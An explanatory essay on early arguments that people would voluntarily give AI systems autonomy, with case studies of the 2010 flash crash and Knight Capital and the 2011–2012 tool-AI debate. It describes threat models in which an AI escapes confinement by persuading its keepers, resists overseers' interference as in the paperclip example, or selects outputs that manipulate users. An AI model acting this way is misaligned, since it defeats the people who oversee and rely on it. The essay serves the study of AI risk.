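# Early arguments that people would hand autonomy and power to AI systems by choice

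## The picture of a confined AI, and the claim that people would release it

Voluntary delegation means people choosing to give an AI system the power to act, rather than the system taking that power. In an older picture of AI risk, a laboratory confines a powerful AI and the danger begins when it escapes. During the 2010s, a small group of writers replied that voluntary delegation could lead to catastrophe on its own. They argued that firms would hand over decisions to save money, armies to react faster, and some individuals because they thought it right, so a dangerous AI might never need to escape. If these writers were right, even perfect confinement would leave a good part of the danger in place.

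### The escape scenario

Most of the early discussion concerned artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy (2015) use the term for a system that performs at or above human level in a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it. A program that can only play chess is narrow AI, even if it beats every grandmaster. An AGI would be more like a new employee who does well whether the firm assigns them to accounts, the warehouse or the legal office. Sotala and Yampolskiy admit that the sharp line between narrow and general AI is a simplification.

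In the usual story around 2010, a research group builds an AGI that becomes better than its programmers at designing AI and improves itself repeatedly until it far exceeds human ability. It escapes from its makers, typically onto the internet, secretly gathers resources and influence, and takes over the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala calls this the "classic" takeover and thinks that most discussion of AGI risk took a similar form.

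The story developed over decades. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces what came next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, took as his default case an AI that improved itself so fast that it would have nearly absolute physical power over the world. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known illustration of why such an AI might do terrible things without malice. In his example, an AI whose only task is making paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops its overseers from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Limiting the task does not obviously help, because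 an AI told to make one million paperclips and then shut down can never be quite certain of its count, so it may turn the planet into a machine for recounting them.

Against that background, the natural answer looked like confinement, or "boxing", which means restricting an AI so that it can affect the world only through channels its keepers allow. Nobody knew how to write down goals that a very capable AI could safely pursue, and confinement made that problem less urgent. Keepers could study an AI with the wrong goals, and perhaps get useful work out of it, as long as it could not act on those goals.

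The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed a similar kind of confinement, but the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought it would fail. He compared the AI to a person locked in a house with only a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the person could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. Many later objections to confinement rested on the same idea, that the AI would escape because it would be too clever for the people guarding it.

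### Oracles, tools, agents and the loop

Some writers hoped to get the benefits of a powerful AI by building it for a restricted job. An oracle is an AI built only to answer questions, like a clerk at a station enquiry desk who tells you which trains run on Sunday but doesn't sell tickets. A tool AI calculates and displays options but leaves every action to a person, as a map application shows three routes and lets the driver decide whether to take one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the idea of tool AI into this debate. An agent carries out the actions it selects, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it picks a path across the carpet and follows it. There is no sharp line between oracles and tools, but both differ from agents because they need a person to perform the last step.

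Military writers have their own vocabulary for that last step. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons by how much a person has to do with each attack. The same words serve for any automatic system:

- With a human in the loop, the machine acts only on a person's command. A bank that holds a payment until the customer presses "approve" works this way.
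- With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can override it, like a driver on cruise control with a foot near the brake.
- With a human out of the loop, no person is involved when the machine acts. An airbag inflates before anyone in the car could decide anything.

These categories describe who is allowed to intervene, which may differ from who actually decides. Human Rights Watch, which opposes fully autonomous weapons, therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous if the person on the loop has such limited supervision that it is effectively an out-of-the-loop weapon. In a footnote, the organisation cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supports such weapons but also wrote that human oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

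### The keepers open the door

Confinement works only if the people who run the AI want to keep it confined. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Kaj Sotala (2016) questioned that assumption, arguing that they may choose to release it. Even if one cautious group confines its AI successfully, this may be of limited benefit if another group later builds an AI and deliberately sets it free. The motives he suggests include profit, competition, moral conviction, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperation.

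An escape is a failure of security, so better security is a sensible response to that risk. But it does nothing to prevent people from deciding to release the AI.

The distinction between escape and release is less clear in practice. Sotala counts an AI that manipulates its guards into opening the door as an escape. But suppose a confined AI honestly offers a cure for a disease, and producing the cure requires access to a laboratory. A keeper who agrees has been persuaded by the AI but also has an excellent reason of their own. Whether to call that an escape or a release seems partly a matter of taste. Voluntary delegation is clearer when the pressure comes from a rival firm or an enemy army, and the AI doesn't need to persuade anyone.

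Sotala presented release as part of a disjunctive argument, which offers several routes to the same outcome, any one of which is enough. Critics had attacked the escape scenario by trying to refute a single step. That works against a conjunctive argument, which needs every step to hold, but to answer a disjunctive one they would have to block every route. Sotala's book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* extended this treatment to other parts of the story, such as how an AI might become dangerously capable and when it might turn against people.

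Voluntary release replaces only the step in which the AI escapes. An AI that is free does no great harm unless it also behaves badly and has enough power for its behaviour to matter. Both conditions need their own arguments, whether the AI escaped or people released it.

### Forerunners before 2010

The part of the 2016 claim about competition goes back to Vinge in 1993. He thought every advance in automation offered such a compelling advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that a law against it would merely ensure that someone else got there first. He applied the same reasoning to safety rules built into an AI. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the AI clearly less able than versions without them, and human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. In this argument, people prefer the unrestricted AI for their own reasons, and the AI does not have to trick them.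 Vinge made the point about dangerous models in a parenthesis, without examples.

Two years later, The Washington Post (1995) printed the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. It contains a gradual form of the idea. Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can, and he considers what happens if the machines make their own decisions. He suggests that people might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they would have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. This is his answer to the objection that humanity would never be foolish enough to hand over all power, since he is suggesting neither a voluntary handover nor a seizure of power by the machines.

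In the process he describes, people gradually let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Society eventually becomes so complex that people are no longer able to make the decisions that keep it running. The machines are then in effective control, and people cannot switch them off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

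This mechanism does not require an AI with hostile aims. It does require that the machines' decisions keep being better than people's, and that nobody preserves the skills or spare capacity needed to go back. Kaczynski asserts both in the passage without arguing for them. His denial that he means a voluntary handover holds only for the handover as a whole, which nobody in his story chooses. People make each small transfer voluntarily, for the sake of better results.

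The passage reached a technical readership through Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He had found it in a preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which reveals only on the next page that Kaczynski wrote it. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reprinted the passage in the magazine *Wired*. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but wrote that he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". The wording in *Wired* differs slightly from the newspaper's. For instance, Kaczynski has people letting machines make "more and more of their decisions", while Joy's version has "more of their decisions". The differences in the lines about drift don't change the meaning.

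Joy made fairly little use of the idea of drift. He was most frightened of self-replication, in which robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines copy themselves and get out of control. That is closer to an escape than to a handover. He did observe that companies were pursuing these technologies under financial incentives and competitive pressures. He also took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about humans merging with robots, and he seemed to Joy to be at peace with the prospect. But Kaczynski's drift would also proceed by people getting used to each change as it came.

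### Three versions of the claim

By the 2010s, the claim that people would give power to AI covered at least three different predictions, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

In the simplest prediction, a group that has confined an AI, or could have, makes a single decision to let it act freely. The group might connect the AI to the internet or, in an example of Sotala's, give it control of a major corporation and unrestricted use of the corporation's resources. Such a release happens on a particular date and on someone's order, so a law or a required second signature could in principle prevent it. Evidence for this prediction would be cases in which people with real authority knowingly accepted a serious danger for some gain.

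When people transfer tasks gradually, there is no single date on which they release the AI. Sotala imagines companies, governments and individuals handing more and more functions to narrow AI systems. Upgrades bring some of these systems to general intelligence, and eventually they make all the decisions. By then, society has built so much around them that they are hard to remove. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already treated growing reliance on AI as a separate argument from a sudden leap in its abilities. They also pointed out that an AI can hold power while carrying out human decisions, if the people who make those decisions come to rely on it. For example, a company might depend on an AI for many small daily tasks without putting it in charge.

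Competitive pressure would drive much of such a transfer, because actors that keep human control lose out when their rivals give it up. A shop whose manager revises prices by hand every Monday may lose customers to one whose software revises them every hour. Sotala expected this pressure to appear while AI was still narrow, which makes the gradual version the easiest to check against commercial and military history. A good test is whether people take tasks back after an automatic system fails. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues later developed this version further. In their abstract, reproduced in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, they argue that people could lose their influence through small increases in AI ability, without any coordinated power-seeking, as machines become more competitive than people in almost every social function.

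Human control can also become a formality while the AI remains confined. Sotala gives the example of an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so no employee wants to risk their job by going against it. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without adequate checking. Sotala adds that the people in charge may lack the time, motivation or intelligence to verify what the AI tells them. This problem matters most for oracles and tools, because their safety depends on the person who performs the last step. It is also hard to detect, because a manager who accepts a hundred recommendations in a row without thinking leaves the same record of approvals as one who checks each recommendation and finds it sound. An observer would have to find out what the manager does when the AI is wrong.

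## The 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

By 2010, firms in the stock and futures markets already let software trade without prior human approval. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a case of machines doing harm before a supervisor could react, and they used high-frequency trading to argue that the owners of an oracle would be tempted to let it act. The loss that nearly destroyed the broker Knight Capital in 2012 is a useful companion case because the regulator recorded what Knight's staff were doing while the software ran.

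### Why nobody approves the trades

In high-frequency trading, software places orders within tiny fractions of a second. The term has no precise legal definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). A typical firm buys from people who want to sell now, sells moments later to people who want to buy, and keeps the small difference in price. It tries to end each day with almost no holdings.

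Speed matters to such a firm largely because its offers go out of date. The E-Mini, for example, is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or $55,000 when the index is at 1,100. Suppose a firm offers to buy at 1,100.00 and sell at 1,100.25, earning $12.50 each time it does both. If news then raises the fair price to 1,101, a faster trader can buy at 1,100.25 before the firm withdraws its offer. The firm loses $37.50 on that contract, as much as it earns from three pairs of trades.

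A firm that had a person approve every price change would lose this race almost every time, because a person needs a second or two just to read a quote and press a key. It would also miss many of the good trades, because the exchange fills orders at the same price in the order they arrive. The independent writer Gwern Branwen later generalised this disadvantage of waiting for a person to act.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, studied E-Mini trades account by account over four days in May 2010. It found that when the fastest traders bought more than they sold in a given second, the price rose in the next second and stayed higher for the following twenty. On the three days before the crash, about 15 high-frequency accounts, out of more than 15,000 accounts in the market, did 34% of all the trading.

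People still write these programs, set their limits and watch the screens, but at best they are on the loop, supervising the trading without approving each trade. *The Financial World of AI* (Davey, 2017) describes accepting the risk of a costly glitch as a simple decision for firms, because the algorithms are faster and more accurate than any human and help keep the firm in business. The pressure is weaker for some investors, such as a pension fund that plans to hold its shares for twenty years and loses little by waiting a minute for someone's signature.

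### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Two American regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staffs published a joint report on 30 September 2010, and most of what follows comes from it.

Investors were already nervous that day about the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but Reuters had identified it in May as the money manager Waddell & Reed.

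The company gave the job to an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "but without regard to price or time". If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm would try to sell 900 in the next. Within the previous year, the same company had made a sale at least as large by combining manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole order took about 20 minutes.

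High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, but they avoid holding large positions, and within minutes they were selling what they had bought. Meanwhile, other buyers were becoming scarce. Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the investigation, gave the figures two weeks after the report in his speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010). Standing orders to buy the E-Mini had covered about 100,000 contracts in the morning and fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon. They covered 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 some four minutes later.

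With few outside buyers left, the fast traders mostly dealt with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the only market where the E-Mini traded, stopped trading for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price more than six index points at once. During the pause traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then set a new opening price by auction, as it does every morning. The price steadied and soon began to climb, although the algorithm still had some 40,000 contracts to sell.

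The worst prices in individual shares came after this, while the E-Mini was recovering. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had withdrawn. Some told Berman's colleagues that prices were moving so fast that they suspected their own data. Others had hit their internal limits on risk or losses. Procter & Gamble fell by 36%. Berman was struck that a minute earlier, when the shares were down 23%, nobody in the market had come up with $25 million to buy them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, some at a penny or less. By 3:08 the E-Mini had almost regained its earlier level, and most shares had recovered too. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

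In a way, people took back control during the crash when firms switched off their trading software, and this made matters worse. Each firm acted prudently for itself, but together they removed the buyers from the market.

### How reselling sped up the seller

The joint report's account depends on a feedback loop between volume and selling, which the blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identified as the central problem. The algorithm treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. But volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly, without any new buyers entering the market.

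Some invented numbers make the effect easier to see. Suppose everyone else trades a steady 10,000 contracts a minute, and the algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's total. If the buyers keep what they buy, each contract the algorithm sells adds one trade to the total. If fast traders pass it around, it may add six trades, or twelve. The algorithm's sales then develop like this:

| Minute | Buyers keep the contracts | Each contract trades 6 times | Each contract trades 12 times |
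|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,056 |

When buyers keep the contracts, sales settle at about 989 contracts a minute. With six trades per contract, they settle at nearly 2,000. With twelve, sales accelerate until the order runs out or something interrupts the selling, because each contract sold creates enough volume to trigger the sale of 1.08 more (12 × 0.09). This happens above about 11 trades per contract (1 ÷ 0.09).

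The real market was messier, since resales spill over into later minutes and other traders come and go, but the scale was similar. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or about 2,700 a minute. At 9% of volume, that corresponds to roughly 30,000 contracts traded a minute. This could happen without the fast traders panicking or intending it, because one program used volume to measure demand while other programs' trades raised volume without adding demand.

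### The dispute over causes

An obvious problem with blaming the large sale is that about half of it went through after 2:45, while the price was rising. Berman accepted that individual sales did not line up with all the price moves, but argued that the order worked indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved over several minutes. The market data company Nanex rejected this too, saying that the algorithm only waited for buyers and never pushed the price down. Later research by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders did wait and the other half took whatever price was available, which complicates the regulators' account slightly but does not refute it. Bart Chilton, one of the CFTC's commissioners, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

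High-frequency traders attracted most of the public blame. An early version of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) concluded that they did not start the crash but seemed to have made it worse. The 2017 version is more restrained. It classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders by their behaviour over the three days before the crash, and found that the relation between price changes and their purchases and sales stayed the same as prices fell on the day. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. They did sell about 2,000 contracts aggressively shortly before the pause, as prices dropped further.

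I think this is the most useful finding for the AI debate, and a slightly uncomfortable one for anyone who wants to prevent such accidents by testing.

The trading programs behaved the same way on the Thursday of the flash crash as they had that Tuesday, when there was no crash. A firm that tested its own software on ordinary days would have found nothing wrong with it.

In April 2015 the American authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash. He had used a program to place large orders to sell E-Minis that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. Such orders give other traders and their software a false signal that a wave of selling is coming. The CFTC alleged that he had done this for hours on 6 May and had contributed to the shortage of buyers. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count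 of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. His plea does not establish that he caused the crash. He had spoofed on many other days when no crash occurred, and he switched his program off some minutes before the market reached its low point.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. Its disaster involved only its own software and the people in charge of it, not feedback between firms. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

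The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new program for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. To take part, Knight updated its router, the software that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

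The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. This would have been harmless if Knight had removed the old function from all eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check. On that server, a customer's order for 100 shares would now make the router buy 100, then another 100, without end.

From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff did not generally read them.

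When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. The monitoring screen gave no alarm, did not display the limits, and fell behind because there was so much trading. The router kept trading while technicians looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

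In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It first estimated its loss at about $440 million, but the SEC's final figure was over $460 million. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm (*Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, Los Angeles Times, 2013), which merged with a competitor within a year.

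Sotala and Yampolskiy's phrase about machines acting "before a human supervisor has a chance to react" only partly fits this case. Knight's staff received e-mails for an hour and a half before the 45 minutes of trading, and they could have disconnected the router at any time. But they did not know what was wrong, and they had no instructions about when to disconnect a system without first identifying the fault. This was a failure of management more than of human reflexes, and a faster or more complicated system would make such a failure more likely.

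Knight did not knowingly risk the firm's survival. Its chief executive had signed a certificate that spring, believing that its controls met the SEC's rules. But Knight had some warning in October 2011, when another of its systems traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking what else might send out mistaken orders. Some of its trading strategies already shut down automatically when losses passed a limit, so it knew how to build such a control but had not put one on the router.

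### From trading software to an oracle

Sotala and Yampolskiy, whose survey first appeared in July 2013, drew on both the crash and competition between traders in their argument about oracles, which runs roughly as follows. High-frequency trading is too fast for a human in the loop, and even investors with longer horizons gain from being quicker than their competitors. Prices reflect many kinds of knowledge, so a trading program improves when it gets faster or better at combining knowledge. Financial firms will therefore adopt most advances towards AGI soon after they appear, with little opportunity for anyone to vet the decisions. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected the same in any broad field that combines high stakes, opponents and a need for speed, and they worried about a military equivalent.

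The objection that speed and intelligence are separable seems reasonable only until firms have to compete on how quickly they understand news. Before then, a cautious firm might ask an oracle each evening which industries look overpriced, have a committee discuss the answer, and leave the split-second work to simple programs that understand nothing. But if a central bank publishes a statement at noon and a rival's AI grasps its meaning in half a second, an analyst who reads the oracle's summary at five past twelve is too late, and so is a committee that meets in the evening.

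The mutual fund's order fits the argument less well. Waddell & Reed was not competing on speed, and it had made a similar sale slowly before. Competitive pressure explains why the fast traders had no human in the loop, but not why a seller with hours to spare used an algorithm that ignored the price. Convenience may be the better explanation. It is a weaker force than competitive pressure, and a simple rule can often overcome it.

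A larger difference is how little the software could do. The selling algorithm could only sell one product at a rate set by one formula, and Power Peg could only send orders to exchanges. Neither could resist being stopped or had any reason to. Most of the damage was financial and much of it was reversible, and the E-Mini recovered in about 20 minutes. The two accidents are therefore good evidence that firms will give up approval of individual actions, but rather poor evidence about what happens when they give a general-purpose system the same freedom.

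### The rules since then

Neither accident led people to take trading back from the software. High-frequency trading continued, and regulators responded mainly by adding automatic controls to it.

Within months of the crash, exchanges began to pause trading in any large stock that moved 10% in five minutes. In 2013 they started to replace these pauses with price bands, which are still in force. For the largest companies, the band is normally 5% either side of the average price over the last five minutes. Trades cannot take place outside the band, and if the quoted price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. A separate halt for the whole market did not take effect in 2010 because prices did not fall far enough. It now pauses trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day and again at 13%, and at 20% it closes the market until the next morning. It stopped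 trading four times in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States.

For brokers, the main safeguard is the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. A broker must have controls that block mistaken orders and orders beyond a preset financial limit before they reach an exchange. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as the first enforcement action under the rule.

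These measures have had mixed results. On 24 August 2015 the price bands set off almost 1,300 pauses, which made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth. The CFTC proposed detailed rules for automated futures trading in 2015, dropped them in 2020 and adopted three general principles instead. Regulators can now see more of the trading than they could in 2010, when Berman's team took three months to assemble the data on share trading. Brokers now report their orders to a single database.

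More recent warnings concern software that learns. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models might all sell at once. It also considered that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. This possibility makes limits on a model's permitted actions less reassuring, since the model could cause stress just by buying and selling. In January 2026 a committee of the British Parliament urged the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests specifically for AI.

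FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, included AI agents in its 2026 oversight report. It warned that agents might act without human validation or exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and suggested that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop. A broker can follow that advice when an agent drafts a letter to a client or prepares a large order. But when an agent quotes prices on an exchange, requiring a person to approve each quote would bring back the delay that firms adopted the software to avoid.

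## The tool AI proposal of 2011 and 2012

Trading firms stopped approving individual orders because a person takes seconds to make a decision that software makes in a fraction of a second. Most decisions are less urgent. A company that asks an AI where to build a factory could easily have a manager read the answer and decide. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, thought people would naturally keep that last step for themselves, and he argued about this for about a year with supporters of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The dispute began over donations. The Institute worked on the theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals are compatible with what people want, and Karnofsky suspected that nobody would need that theory if the first AGI was a tool that left decisions to people.

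### A program that only reports

*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited transcript of their call on 10 May 2011 and the emails they exchanged over the following six weeks. Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who built Skype, supported the Institute and estimated a double-digit percentage chance that humanity would die in an AGI disaster. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call and doubted whether the Institute's ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI would apply to anything that actually happened.

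On the phone, Karnofsky suggested that a computer able to calculate the consequences of different actions could simply report them. Tallinn worried that the calculation could be dangerous, because a very powerful program might turn the planet into computing hardware to find or test its answer. Karnofsky replied by email that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic without rewriting their own code. If people came to understand prediction as well as they understood arithmetic, they could run the method on better hardware and get an AI that only calculated and reported.

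On 13 May Tallinn raised a different worry, that even if such a program did not modify its own code, someone could connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. He imagined a master program that repeatedly queries it for which data packets to send to the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered with two lines of code, one to predict the result of a hypothetical action and one to print the prediction. He agreed that this would be enormously dangerous, but mainly because a human user might take over the world with it.

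Two days later he compared the idea to Google Maps. The user names a destination, the program displays a route, and the user can ask for a different one. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive the car unless somebody connects the car to it as a "master", which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

On 18 May he sent a fuller program. In plain words, it runs like this:

```
goal = what the user wants
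for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = how well the outcome meets the goal
    if score beats the best so far, remember this action
report(best action)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a measure of success. The loop then goes through a fixed list of possible actions. It predicts the outcome of each one from a fixed set of data, scores that outcome, and keeps the action only if it scores higher than every earlier one. The last line displays the best action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and assumptions. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could do in 2011.

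Suppose a shop pays £2 for an item and asks the program for the most profitable price. The program predicts 100 sales at £4, 90 at £5 and 60 at £6, which gives profits of £200, £270 and £240, so it selects £5. If its last line is `report`, it recommends £5 and the manager decides what to do, but if the last line is `execute`, it changes the price itself. The earlier lines are the same in both versions, including any mistake in the sales forecast.

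Tallinn's master program narrows the difference between a tool and an agent further, because nobody has to change the tool's last line. A second program can read the recommended price every hour, enter it in the till and request a new one. The original program still only reports, but the two together are an agent. Whoever connects them need not have built the tool, or even know the person who did.

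### The time spent waiting for people

On 25 May Tallinn asked whether Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would be "rather trivial". Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely," adding that a program that could only send data packets might achieve less than a well-funded person with a working body.

Tallinn also asked about a world in which several groups owned such systems. He expected "enormous strategic pressure" on each group to make its system predict better, sabotage the others, and reduce the time its system spent waiting for the next human interaction.

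Waiting for a person would matter more as the systems improved. For example, with invented numbers, suppose a program takes one minute to produce a plan and its owner takes 59 minutes to read the plan and carry it out. Making the program ten times faster shortens the whole cycle only from 60 minutes to 59.1. If a rival's program carries out its own plans almost instantly, the same speedup takes it from one cycle a minute to ten.

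Karnofsky accepted that the pressure would exist but didn't think it was very relevant. He expected the first owner of such a system to have a decisive advantage. That owner could ask for superweapons and gain control of the world before anyone else had a comparable system, and a week's head start would be plenty. The owner would have time to read the plans, and Karnofsky said that in that position, letting the AGI loose would be "the last thing I'd want to do". He thought it very unlikely that several reckless owners would compete with one another.

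So their disagreement about competitive pressure concerned how close the rivals would be. An owner who is safely ahead can wait for a person, but owners who are level with each other may feel that they can't. Neither man offered evidence about which situation was more likely.

By 24 June Tallinn had summarized Karnofsky's position as a probability of at least 99% that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AGI. Tallinn gave this combination less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky replied that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough for their purposes. He also thought that their differences had less to do with computer science than with philosophy and with "how would people likely use a particular sort of AI". This seems right, but unfortunately their six weeks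 of emails discuss code much more than people.

### Karnofsky's post of May 2012

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute to donors. He posted it on 11 May 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of the Institute's supporters wrote. He objected that the Institute's scenario required too many things to happen together, and that it neglected the difference between tools and agents.

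By then Karnofsky had reduced the program to two instructions. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate results and good alternatives, whereas the agent carries out the action. Programmers can choose either version if they can separate the calculation from the action, and he believed most or all modern software allowed this. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed its best candidate answers with their scores.

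He insisted that a tool was different from the oracles the Institute discussed, which he understood as AIs that have dangerous goals and that their keepers restrain by force. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no goal that it could advance by tricking the user.

Some people had told Karnofsky that humans would choose to build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrace other teams. He did not really deny it. He wrote that a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and would be unlikely to use a theory of Friendliness that slowed the project down. He concluded that the right protection was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a good answer to an institute that wants money for theory, but it does not show that people will keep their tools as tools.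 Karnofsky also assumed that whoever releases an agent knows that the act is reckless, which would not be true of a firm that believes its system is safe.

Karnofsky expected people to hand over some tasks, and he approved of it. A tool that needed more data could at first propose ways of collecting them and wait for permission. Its owners could then let it skip particular human reviews once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. This is ordinary good engineering, but it also gradually transfers decisions to a machine because of its good track record. Whether that is safe depends on whether the record covers the situations that matter, and the trading programs of May 2010 behaved the same way during the crash as they had on the days before it.

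### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) called four components of the program of 18 May "magical", meaning that nobody had explained how they would work. The program was supposed to understand what the user wants, have a model of the world good enough to predict the results of any action, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain that plan to the user.

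The loop through all possible actions cannot be meant literally. If a plan has 20 steps with 10 options at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need more than 3,000 years. Even Google Maps does not examine every route. A real planner has to search selectively, so its recommendation depends on how it searches as well as what the user asked for.

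Yudkowsky also doubted that engineers could get superhuman plans by running the human method of prediction on faster hardware. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by inventing a method unlike the one people use to solve a cube by hand. A planner that improved on humanity's best work would need to do this kind of original research and write its own programs, which would make it much less like a calculator.

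His criticism of the `report` line matters most for the safety of tools. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a planning program recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein would cure cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein folds as predicted. They would still perform the last step themselves, but they would be taking the answer on faith instead of checking it.

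Yudkowsky used an example from a LessWrong commenter, Viliam_Bur, to reply to the obvious remedy of requiring plans that people can understand. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no treatment cost and makes the forecast come true.

The example is contrived, and it works only if the program takes the patient's reaction into account when selecting its output. To rule this out, Karnofsky proposed in the comments that a fixed procedure should display the plan and answer questions about its effects, without trying to maximise anything. Yudkowsky thought such a procedure would be very hard to write. Suppose two plans would rescue a grandmother from a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A program with no information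 that she values the music may leave its loss out of the list of effects, and a program that lists every physical change would never finish.

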